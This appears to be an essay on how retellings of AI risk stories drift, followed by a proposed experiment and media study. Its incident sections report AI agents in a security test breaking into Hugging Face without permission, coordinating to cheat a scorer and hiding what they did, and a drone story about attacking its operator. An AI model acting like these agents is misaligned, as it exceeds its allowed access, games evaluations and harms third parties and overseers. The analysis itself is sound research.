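Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people lost a different part of the paperclip story. In the usual version, people ask an AI for paperclips and get far too many. This is an outer alignment failure, in which the designers give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the system ends up with a goal that its designers didn't aim for and that seems arbitrary to them. The discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* quotes him in October 2022 calling the usual lesson "false and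 not valuable".

The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives Yudkowsky's account of what he intended. The new name refers to tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask a factory to make. But the early records don't show that his version came first.

| Version | How the AI gets its goal |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's mailing-list message, March 2003 | His remark about paperclips gives no explanation. |
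| Bostrom's paper, 2003 | Well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design its goals. |
| Another mailing-list message, February 2004 | Somebody builds a machine that wants paperclips. |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | People give a factory AI the goal of maximizing paperclip production. |
| Alignment Forum entry, as of April 2023 | Designers aim for another goal, and the AI converges on this one. |

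Yudkowsky's message is about five months older than the conference where Bostrom presented his paper. Bostrom probably wrote the paper well before then, so the dates don't settle who thought of the example first. The 2004 message, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, advises people who want something other than paperclips not to build "a paperclip optimization process". That sounds like a warning about choosing the wrong goal.

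Bostrom's 2003 wording doesn't exactly fit either of the later readings. He blames a mistake in designing the goals, which is close to an outer alignment failure, but he doesn't say that anyone asked for paperclips. In 2014 Bostrom, who made the story famous, told a version in which someone does ask for them, so the reading that Yudkowsky rejects did not come only from careless retellers.

The case for Yudkowsky's reading rests largely on his memory of what he meant nearly twenty years earlier. He believes he wrote an earlier message explaining the idea, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. His memory may be accurate, but unless the message is found, nobody can use it as the seed for comparing later versions. *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote with others, defines the machine by the actions it prefers and leaves open how it came to prefer them.

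Reference works also changed whom they credited with the idea. The LessWrong Wiki's older entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with first describing it, while the Alignment Forum's newer entry credits Yudkowsky with first mentioning it. Anyone who took the newer entry as the original would be comparing one retelling with another.

If the inner alignment version did come first, people replaced a difficult idea about training with the familiar plot of a wish that goes wrong, as in the story of King Midas. That would fit a general drift toward familiar stories, but it is not evidence of a drift toward stories about machines that hate people. The change might have made the argument less alarming. One reader in the discussion about Yudkowsky's complaint suggested that people who rightly conclude that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer may then dismiss AI risk altogether.

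### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone scored points by destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to spare some sites, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

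News organizations around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the outcome was plausible even though nobody had tested it.

The important change was therefore from a possible event to one that had happened. This change made the story much more alarming, but it occurred at the start of the chain, in Hamilton's talk or the society's summary of it. The journalists who called the event a simulation were repeating what their source said. The drone's motive also stayed much the same. It attacked because the operator was keeping it from earning points, which makes the story another example of a badly specified goal.

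People who hear only that the drone story was false may wrongly conclude that the reasoning behind it was false too. A thought experiment can't show how often drones would behave this way, but the reasoning about points doesn't depend on whether the Air Force ran the test.

### Chatbots that seemed to wake up

In 2025 several news organizations interviewed people who believed that ChatGPT had become conscious, or that they had awakened it themselves. Some thought it had given them a spiritual mission. These reports seem at first to support the hypothesis strongly, since people ended up describing a language model as a newly conscious being.

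Stories of malevolent and awakening machines are difficult to use as evidence about retelling. A chatbot can write that it has awakened, especially after a user has spent hours encouraging the idea, so a person who repeats the claim may be quoting it correctly. In that case, the change would have happened during the conversation between the user and the chatbot. Only a complete log could show which of them introduced the idea, and news reports usually print extracts.

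Language models can also move toward this theme without a person taking part. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, they regularly turned to consciousness and then to spiritual subjects, a pattern it called an attractor state. The copies may have been following patterns in their training text, which includes much fiction and philosophy about thinking machines. This is not evidence that the model is conscious, and people retelling a news story might behave differently.

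### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. This incident is a better case than the others because outside investigators examined the agents' written reasoning, so later versions of the story can be compared with their findings.

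The investigators were two employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, and one of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding" how the test's automated scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a way to pass anyway.

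According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they expected it to help with cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Nothing in this account resembles hatred or a revolt against humanity. When agents wrote about disguising what they had done, they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But the inclination to help peers also doesn't fit a simple story about a machine with one badly specified goal.

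This account is the best available record of the agents' motives, but it is still an interpretation. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search them. They could not question the main model in the attack.

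The earliest reports gave a simpler motive. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reported that an agent had worked out that Hugging Face held the answer sheet and broke in "in a bid to cheat". Ingram, in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, compared this to a friend who hacks into your laptop to get the answers to a test. The agents did cheat, but getting the answers was apparently not their main goal. The mistake came from the limited evidence available that week, since OpenAI itself had announced that the models were trying to find a solution to the test. Ingram's comparison also shows that human motives can make a machine seem less frightening, because a friend who cheats is much less unsettling than an AI that nobody understands.

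### Where the malice appeared

Some people who wrote about the incident mentioned familiar fiction in order to reject the comparison. Ingram asked readers not to imagine a "Terminator-style scenario". Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* mentioned "a rogue 'Skynet'" but said the reality was far less theatrical. A ZDNET article reposted on SoylentNews criticized the media for making it look as though ChatGPT attacked out of "volition and malice".

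Semafor's report doesn't match that complaint, since it described an agent trying to cheat on a test. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, reported a security group's view that goal-driven behavior was a bigger risk than malicious intent. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* used the more suggestive word "rogue", which can mean disobedient without meaning hateful. In these examples, malice comes up mainly when someone denies it. But a few articles can't represent all the coverage, and other outlets may well have described a malicious machine.

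On August 30 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account of three "secret AI civilizations" that had arisen one after another at OpenAI, and he described their agents as if they were conscious. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a response by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who quotes Patel's descriptions of agents that became "giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and "died trying". Patel also suggested that a stretch of work had probably felt to an agent like a week of banging its head against a wall. Seth replied that the agents feel nothing and were never alive.

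The material that Patel was retelling already described the agents in human terms. One agent had written "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents as excited and report what the agents believed. David Rein, a METR employee who had not worked on the investigation, called the agents "a complex mini-society", though Patel's word, "civilization", is grander. Patel's account also covered three months of events, while the investigators concentrated on one week, so he must have drawn on other sources.

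Seth's criticism applies more strongly to some of these phrases than to others. Describing an agent as wanting a passing score can help predict what it will do, whether or not it feels anything. But saying that it felt a week go by adds an experience that no transcript could confirm. Seth also compared the agents to water finding its way down a slope. That comparison removes the feelings, but it also removes the planning and division of work that made the incident unusual.

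A small omission can make a motive seem nobler. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that agents were, "in their own terms", sacrificing themselves for the "swarm". Wijk and colleagues do describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. However, the agents that recruited them often looked for ones with little of their budget left, and one recruiter argued that the other agent had no score left to lose. With those details, the decision looks less like heroism and more like an experiment with little at stake.

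### An alarming version and its source notes

The website *The Hugging Face Incident* explains the case in large numbers and short sentences, and readers can compare its headlines with its notes.

| Headline claim | What the notes or the investigators report |
|---|---|
| 1,200 agents "broke out and started coordinating" | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. |
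| 20 "that we know of" wondered if it was wrong | In at least 20 transcripts, the reasoning asks whether to join the attack or other cheating or hacking. |
| 3 considered warning humans | Three quotations ask whether to warn humans. |
| 0 did | The investigators found no evidence that any agent tried. |

The last line changes the most. The investigators had to rely on AI tools they considered unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. Finding no warning is good evidence that warnings were rare, but it doesn't prove there were none. According to the site, humans who did the same would have committed multiple felonies. This comparison conveys how serious the attack was, but it can also lead readers to picture 700 criminals.

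The site's basic message is still sound, since hundreds of agents did attack a company without permission. Other alarming accounts were accurate too. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered the attack the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared, and wrote that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind the test, told Doan and Anderson that models had cheated on it before, but only within the test environment.

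Some of the people closest to the evidence were among the most alarmed. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". Mother Jones quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal judgment, and other experts might disagree. But she expected AI to become much more capable within months, and her argument doesn't assume that the agents hate anyone.

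### Accounts that became more reassuring

Several writers portrayed the agents as more harmless than the investigators later found them to be. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work "cheating". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compared the attacker to a bear and quoted a security researcher who attributed the attack more to weak defenses than to great skill. Both articles appeared about four weeks before METR described the agents' reasoning and large-scale cooperation. They relied on thinner evidence, so it would be unfair to count them as distortions of the later report.

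Later accounts are better evidence of drift. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarized an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that drew on the accounts by OpenAI and METR, so the story had been retold at least twice. Townhall wrote that the 1,200 agents were really "one model run 1,200 times", which makes a coordinated group sound like the same test repeated many times. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI was running several different models. Even copies of one model can work together, and these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

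In October, Higgins (2026) went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking", but had been poorly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server. The poor restrictions matter, but the investigators describe both an attack and extensive efforts to cheat. In the Hindustan Times version, the software was automating the discovery of security weaknesses, "As it is supposed to". This leaves out that nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face.

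The retellers' opinions about blame may explain these differences better than memory does. Townhall used the human failures at OpenAI to argue against expanding government authority over AI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also emphasized human decisions in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, but to argue that investigators should hold the company responsible. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel made a similar point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, summing up the companies' message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that warnings about dangerous technology also advertise how powerful it is.

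If they are right, a company can benefit from a story about an independent machine, and such a story could spread even if it were no easier to remember. But people can be responsible for an outcome even when a machine acted on its own. OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for the test, and the agents then did something OpenAI had not asked for. An account that includes only one of these facts will mislead people about what to fix.

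A later version can also be more accurate than an earlier one. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach records how the organizations updated their statements. For example, OpenAI later clarified that some other incidents were separate and that its Astra model had not been involved. Dubach argues that such changes are useful as long as the organizations date them. A researcher who treated every departure from the first statement as a distortion would count these corrections as errors.

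### Why striking distortions are easier to find

People record retellings that surprise or annoy them. Marcus wrote about Patel's account because it was widely read and, in his view, misleading. Few people write articles about journalists who describe an AI's motive correctly, so a collection of published examples will overrepresent distortions.

Critics' choice of examples could make hateful machines seem much more common in retellings than they are. Suppose people retell an AI risk argument 1,000 times. In 50 retellings the machine comes to hate humans, in another 50 the argument becomes duller and more reassuring, and in 900 the machine's motive stays the same. Critics discuss half of the hateful versions and 2 percent of the others. Someone who collects the critics' examples will find that 25 of 44, or 57 percent, are hateful versions, although hatred appeared in only 5 percent of the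 retellings.

The collected examples also reflect the critics' interests. Seth was looking for unwarranted human language, and Nguyen and colleagues were looking for words that excuse a company. Both found it, but neither set out to count how often it occurred. The drone story became a standard example partly because Hamilton had to correct it. Many speakers also described AI risks accurately to audiences that year, but nobody had a reason to collect those talks.

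Reassuring distortions may be even harder to find than accurate retellings. Someone who hears that an AI "accessed an outside server" may not think the story is worth repeating, and then it leaves no record.

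## How to test whether AI risk arguments drift

Predictions about how AI risk arguments drift are still based on experiments about other topics. A laboratory experiment and a study of real texts could together test these predictions. In the experiment, researchers would choose the message and the people who retell it, so they could find out what causes a change. The study of real texts would show whether similar changes happen when writers decide for themselves what to repeat.

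### Two versions of one argument

An experiment on AI risk arguments needs an alarming seed and a reassuring one that match in other respects, so that it can distinguish an attractor from a steady rise in alarm. The paired stories in *From Storytelling to Facebook* differed in a single detail, but paired arguments need to differ in a few more, because changing only the conclusion would leave premises that no longer support it. Here is one possible pair, which participants would read as the views of an invented researcher.

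| Part of the argument | Alarming seed | Reassuring seed |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Within 20 years, companies will probably use AI systems that carry out long projects on their own. | Same |
| Second premise | Training will almost always give these systems goals that nobody intended. | Training will almost never give these systems goals that nobody intended. |
| Third premise | A system with such a goal would try to stop people switching it off, because it could not reach the goal if it were off. It would have nothing against people. | Same |
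| Fourth premise | Engineers would probably notice too late to stop it. | Engineers would probably notice in time to stop it. |
| Estimate | There is a 60 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI. | There is a 1 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI. |
| Hedge | This is a rough guess. | Same |

The researchers should write four of these pairs about different dangers, such as misuse, so that the results don't depend on one text. Afterwards, they should tell participants that the researcher and the estimates in the texts were fictional.

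### Who retells it and what they can see

About a week before the experiment, the researchers would ask volunteers how likely it is that people will permanently lose control of AI. Those who answer between 5 and 15 percent would form a doubtful group, and those who answer between 30 and 50 percent a worried one. For both groups, one seed would start above the tellers' own estimates and the other below them. The study would leave out the firmest skeptics, who answer zero, because no seed could start below that.

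Each chain would contain five people from the same group, because chains that mix people with very different priors can end with messages that neither group's beliefs would predict. Each person would read a message, spend a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, and then rewrite the message as if retelling it to a friend.

In half of the chains, everyone after the first person also reads the seed. In the other half, they read an unrelated article of the same length instead, so both groups read the same amount. Jagiello and Hills brought the original articles back only once, so they could not test whether constant access keeps changes from building up. The first tellers in all chains read both the seed and the unrelated article, so any difference between the two halves at that point is due to chance.

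### What to measure

| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Premises kept | Count how many of the four premises the message still contains, in any wording. |
| Hedges kept | Among the claims that survive, count how many still have their hedge. |
| Stated probability | Record any number or phrase, then ask new readers what probability the message conveys. |
| Attributed motive | Record whether the machine has an unintended goal, a grudge against people, a newly awakened mind, or no stated motive. |
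| Reader's own estimate | Ask the same new readers how likely they think the outcome is. |

Two new readers, one doubtful and one worried, would read the last message from each chain. Other new readers would read the seeds. The readers should be new because writing a message may change a teller's mind. Another group should answer the screening question twice without reading anything about AI. People who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, and without this group the researchers could mistake that change for the effect of a message.

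Five independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so the researchers should name one main outcome in advance. A good choice is new readers' estimate of the probability that the last message conveys, because it measures danger even in messages that contain no number.

### How many chains the study needs

Messages in the same chain are not independent, so the number that matters is the number of chains. To compare two conditions, the approximate number of chains needed in each is

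n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 percent power). For a medium difference of d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 chains per condition, and the exact calculation gives 64. With two conditions and five people per chain, the experiment requires 640 people.

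A team that counted messages instead of chains might stop at 13 chains per condition, because these produce 65 messages. It would then have about a 23 percent chance of detecting the same difference in the final messages. The protocol *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* specifies 16 chains per condition, which gives 80 percent power only if two conditions differ by about one standard deviation.

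The AI study combines two seeds, two groups of tellers and two levels of access, which makes eight conditions. With 16 chains in each condition, 640 people would still be enough to compare, say, all 64 worried chains with all 64 doubtful ones. But the researchers would also want to know whether access to the original reduces the influence of the tellers' beliefs, which means comparing two differences and doubles the standard error. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between the two differences would take four times as many chains, or 2,560 people. With 640, the power would be about 29 percent.

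The larger study is affordable. *From Storytelling to Facebook* reports paying participants £9.60 an hour. At that rate, paying 2,560 people for a 20-minute task would cost about £8,200, plus fees and payments to the new readers. Coding their messages could cost more.

### What a mixed-effects model adds

A comparison of final messages ignores the first four in each chain. A mixed-effects model uses all five and takes into account that they belong together. For the number of premises kept, it could be

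premises = β₀ + β₁ × position + β₂ × group + β₃ × position × group + u + v × position + error

If "group" is 0 for doubtful tellers and 1 for worried ones, β₁ is the change per retelling among doubtful tellers, and β₃ is the worried tellers' rate minus the doubtful tellers' rate. If doubtful chains lose 0.3 premises per retelling and worried chains lose 0.5, β₃ is −0.2, and the gap between the groups grows by one premise over five retellings.

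The terms u and v differ from chain to chain. A chain with a careful first teller might have a high u because it starts with more premises, and v lets each chain lose premises at its own speed. Without v, the model can understate the uncertainty in the difference in speed, because it counts every message in a few fast-losing chains as separate evidence. The model in *From Storytelling to Facebook* let chains differ in how much they kept overall but not in how quickly they lost it. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, a study of invented signaling systems, included both terms. Its model also allowed change along the chain to follow a curve, which would suit retold arguments because Moussaïd and colleagues found the heaviest losses at the first two positions.

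The same study allowed for differences among the meanings that people had to signal. A study of AI risk arguments could do the same for premises, since some are easier to remember than others. The outcome would then be whether each premise survived retelling, so the model would need to be logistic.

Even with the model, five related messages estimate an average less precisely than five independent ones would. If messages in the same chain have a correlation of 0.5, five of them give about the same precision as 1.7 independent messages.

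### Coding the messages

The researchers should write the checklist before they collect any messages. Otherwise, they may add items after noticing interesting changes. *From Storytelling to Facebook* used checklists of 9 to 11 items per story and scored "a number of cases" separately from "the correct number of cases". An AI checklist should likewise score whether a retelling gives a probability separately from whether it gives the right one.

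Coders should not know the predictions, the message's position in the chain, or the group and access condition it came from. They can often guess the seed, because a message that mentions 60 percent probably began with the alarming version. Even recent studies do not always use blind coding. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* reports that the researchers knew which participants were autistic when they scored the retellings.

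Two people should code at least a large random sample of the messages independently. The two coders in *From Storytelling to Facebook* agreed 94 percent of the time, but coders who tick boxes at random also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a kappa of 0.879, which implies that the coders would have agreed about half the time by chance. Correcting for chance matters even more for rare items. If each coder finds a grudge against people in 5 percent of messages, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so 94 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.37.

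Jagiello and Hills reported a Cronbach's alpha above 0.96 between an experimenter who knew the hypothesis and a group of coders who did not. Alpha measures whether coders' counts rise and fall together, so a coder who counted two extra negative statements in every message could still get a perfect score. That would matter in a study that compares messages with their seed.

A language model could code all 2,560 messages cheaply, but only after the researchers have compared its coding with people's. Two people could code 400 messages from every condition and position. The researchers would use half to improve the model's instructions and keep the other half for a single final test. They should check each item separately and look for errors that are more common in some conditions. A model that often misses premises in short messages would make chains seem to lose premises faster than they do.

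Rare items again need special care, because most of the model's detections can be wrong. Suppose 2 percent of messages describe a machine with a grudge, and the model flags 90 percent of these but also 5 percent of the others. It would flag 6.7 percent of all messages, and nearly three-quarters of those would contain no grudge. A person should therefore check every message the model flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

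Language models could also retell the seed messages in a pilot study to test whether the checklist works. However, models often recognize such experiments, and they can't replace the human tellers.

### What each result would mean

The researchers should publish their predictions and their rules for interpreting the results before the first person reads a seed message. They would apply these rules separately to doubtful and worried tellers.

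| Conclusion | Danger conveyed by the alarming version | Danger conveyed by the reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Rises or stays the same | Rises |
| Attenuation | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
| Attractor | Falls toward the predicted level | Rises toward the predicted level |
| No systematic drift | Changes by less than a margin set in advance | Changes by less than a margin set in advance |

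*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* gives a way to estimate where an attractor is. The method fits a straight line that predicts a chain's final value from its starting value:

final = I + s × start

If s is between −1 and 1, the attractor is at I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose doubtful tellers turn the 60 percent seed into 20 percent and the 1 percent seed into 8 percent. Then s is about 0.20 and the attractor is at about 10 percent, in the middle of that group's screening answers. If worried tellers turn the same seeds into 46 and 28 percent, their attractor is at about 40 percent. Attractors this close to each group's own beliefs would strongly support the convergence model.

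Merely finding an attractor would mean much less, because the formula almost always produces one. The study of language models found one for every combination of model, task and text property it tested. It also used the first 10 steps of each chain to predict where the chain would be after 50. Researchers studying human chains could extend some of them to ten tellers and check whether the later messages stay near the predicted level.

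Vague messages could create a false attractor. If the last message in a chain says only that AI might be dangerous, readers may guess the probability from their own beliefs, and the chains from both seeds will seem to have reached the same level. The researchers can reduce this problem by letting readers answer that the message gives no idea of the probability. They can also compare the answers of the two readers of each message. If the answers depend on the reader's group and not on the group that retold the message, the convergence came from the readers' beliefs, not from the retelling.

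A high attractor could look like amplification. If worried tellers moved estimates toward 90 percent, the estimates in both versions would rise. An additional seed at 95 percent would distinguish the two explanations, because its estimate would fall if the attractor were at 90 percent, but not if tellers generally made messages more alarming.

To conclude that there is no systematic drift, the researchers need to show that any average change is too small to matter, which a nonsignificant test alone doesn't do. Suppose they decide that changes of less than 10 points in the alarming version are too small to matter. If the change has a standard deviation of 20 points, 64 chains would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 points on either side of the average. An average change of 2 points would count as no systematic drift, but an average of 7 would be inconclusive because the interval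 would extend past 10. The threshold should be much smaller for the reassuring version, where a rise from 1 to 11 percent would be large. The researchers should also report how much the changes vary across chains, because half could rise by 20 points and half fall by 20 without changing the average.

Attributed motives need a separate test. No machine in the seeds has a grudge, so even occasional additions would make grudges more common. The researchers should start another 64 chains with a machine that has a grudge and measure how often tellers remove it, to find out whether a hostile machine is an attractor. Suppose tellers add a grudge to 5 percent of the messages that lack one and remove it from 20 percent of the messages that have one. The share of messages with a hostile machine would then settle at 5 / (5 + 20), or 20 percent. In chains that began without a grudge, the share would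 reach about 15 percent after five retellings. A researcher who saw only that rise might report an attractor, even though tellers were four times as likely to remove an existing grudge as to add a new one.

### Following real texts from paper to post

The companion study would compare papers about AI risk with the press releases, articles and social media posts that describe them. The researchers should start from a list of papers, because a search for distorted articles would mostly find famous mistakes. They could list every paper on severe harm from AI that came with a press release or company announcement in a given year and choose 100 at random. For each paper, they would look for all articles about it published in the next 30 days, pick up to three at random, and then sample posts that link to those articles. Papers that received no coverage should stay in the results, because going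 unreported is also a possible outcome.

Next, the researchers have to find each text's parent, the version its writer worked from. Coverage of Jagiello and Hills's experiment shows how they might do this. The University of Warwick's press release named the paper, so the paper is certainly its parent. Pacific Standard quoted Hills on "consistent reductions in real-world risks". The press release has nearly the same sentence, but it ends with "threats", so the magazine probably used a slightly different version of the release.

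The magazine also described 154 people in 14 chains of eight, which would be only 112 people. The paper has the same mismatch, because its description leaves out the 42 people in the extra branches created when the chains forked. Two texts are unlikely to share this mismatch by chance, so some of the magazine's information came from the paper, directly or through another text. The article opens with an Ebola outbreak, although the participants read about nuclear energy or food additives. A coder who had only the press release might think the magazine invented this example, but the paper's introduction discusses Ebola.

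If an article has two sources, coders should check both before recording an addition or a loss. The main analysis should include only texts whose sources are certain from a link, a citation or the writer's own account, and the researchers should report how many texts they excluded. They also need dated copies of every text, because publishers edit pages after posting them.

Not every difference from the parent is drift. Suppose a paper estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

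| Later text | Classification |
|---|---|
| The paper warns of a serious risk from AI. | Summary |
| The paper's estimate of 10 percent is far too high. | Disagreement |
| The paper's author has since lowered her estimate to 5 percent. | Deliberate revision |
| The paper gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. | Drift |

To distinguish disagreement from drift, coders should record what a writer attributes to the paper separately from what the writer believes. A change counts as deliberate revision if the writer announces it in the text or confirms it when asked. Otherwise, coders should mark the reason for the change as unknown.

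The effect of summarizing is harder to separate from drift, because even accurate summaries could omit reassurances more often than warnings. The researchers could pay people to summarize each paper directly, at the same length as the article. Articles that convey more danger than these summaries would support amplification, and articles that convey less would support attenuation, because the need to be brief could not explain either difference. To support an attractor, press coverage would have to make alarming papers milder and reassuring papers more alarming, in both cases by more than the direct summaries do.

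Articles about the same paper are not independent, so the unit of analysis is the paper, just as it is the chain in laboratory experiments. Because the researchers compare each paper with its own coverage, about 34 papers with coverage would give 80 percent power to detect a medium change. The results should include a simple average and one weighted by audience, since a mistake in a national newspaper reaches more people than one on a small website.

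Writers also choose which papers to cover, so this study cannot show what caused a change. But if messages become more alarming only in the laboratory, the researchers could look at what journalists do differently, such as checking the paper or calling its author. If they become more alarming only in the press, choices by editors and press officers would be a more likely cause than memory.
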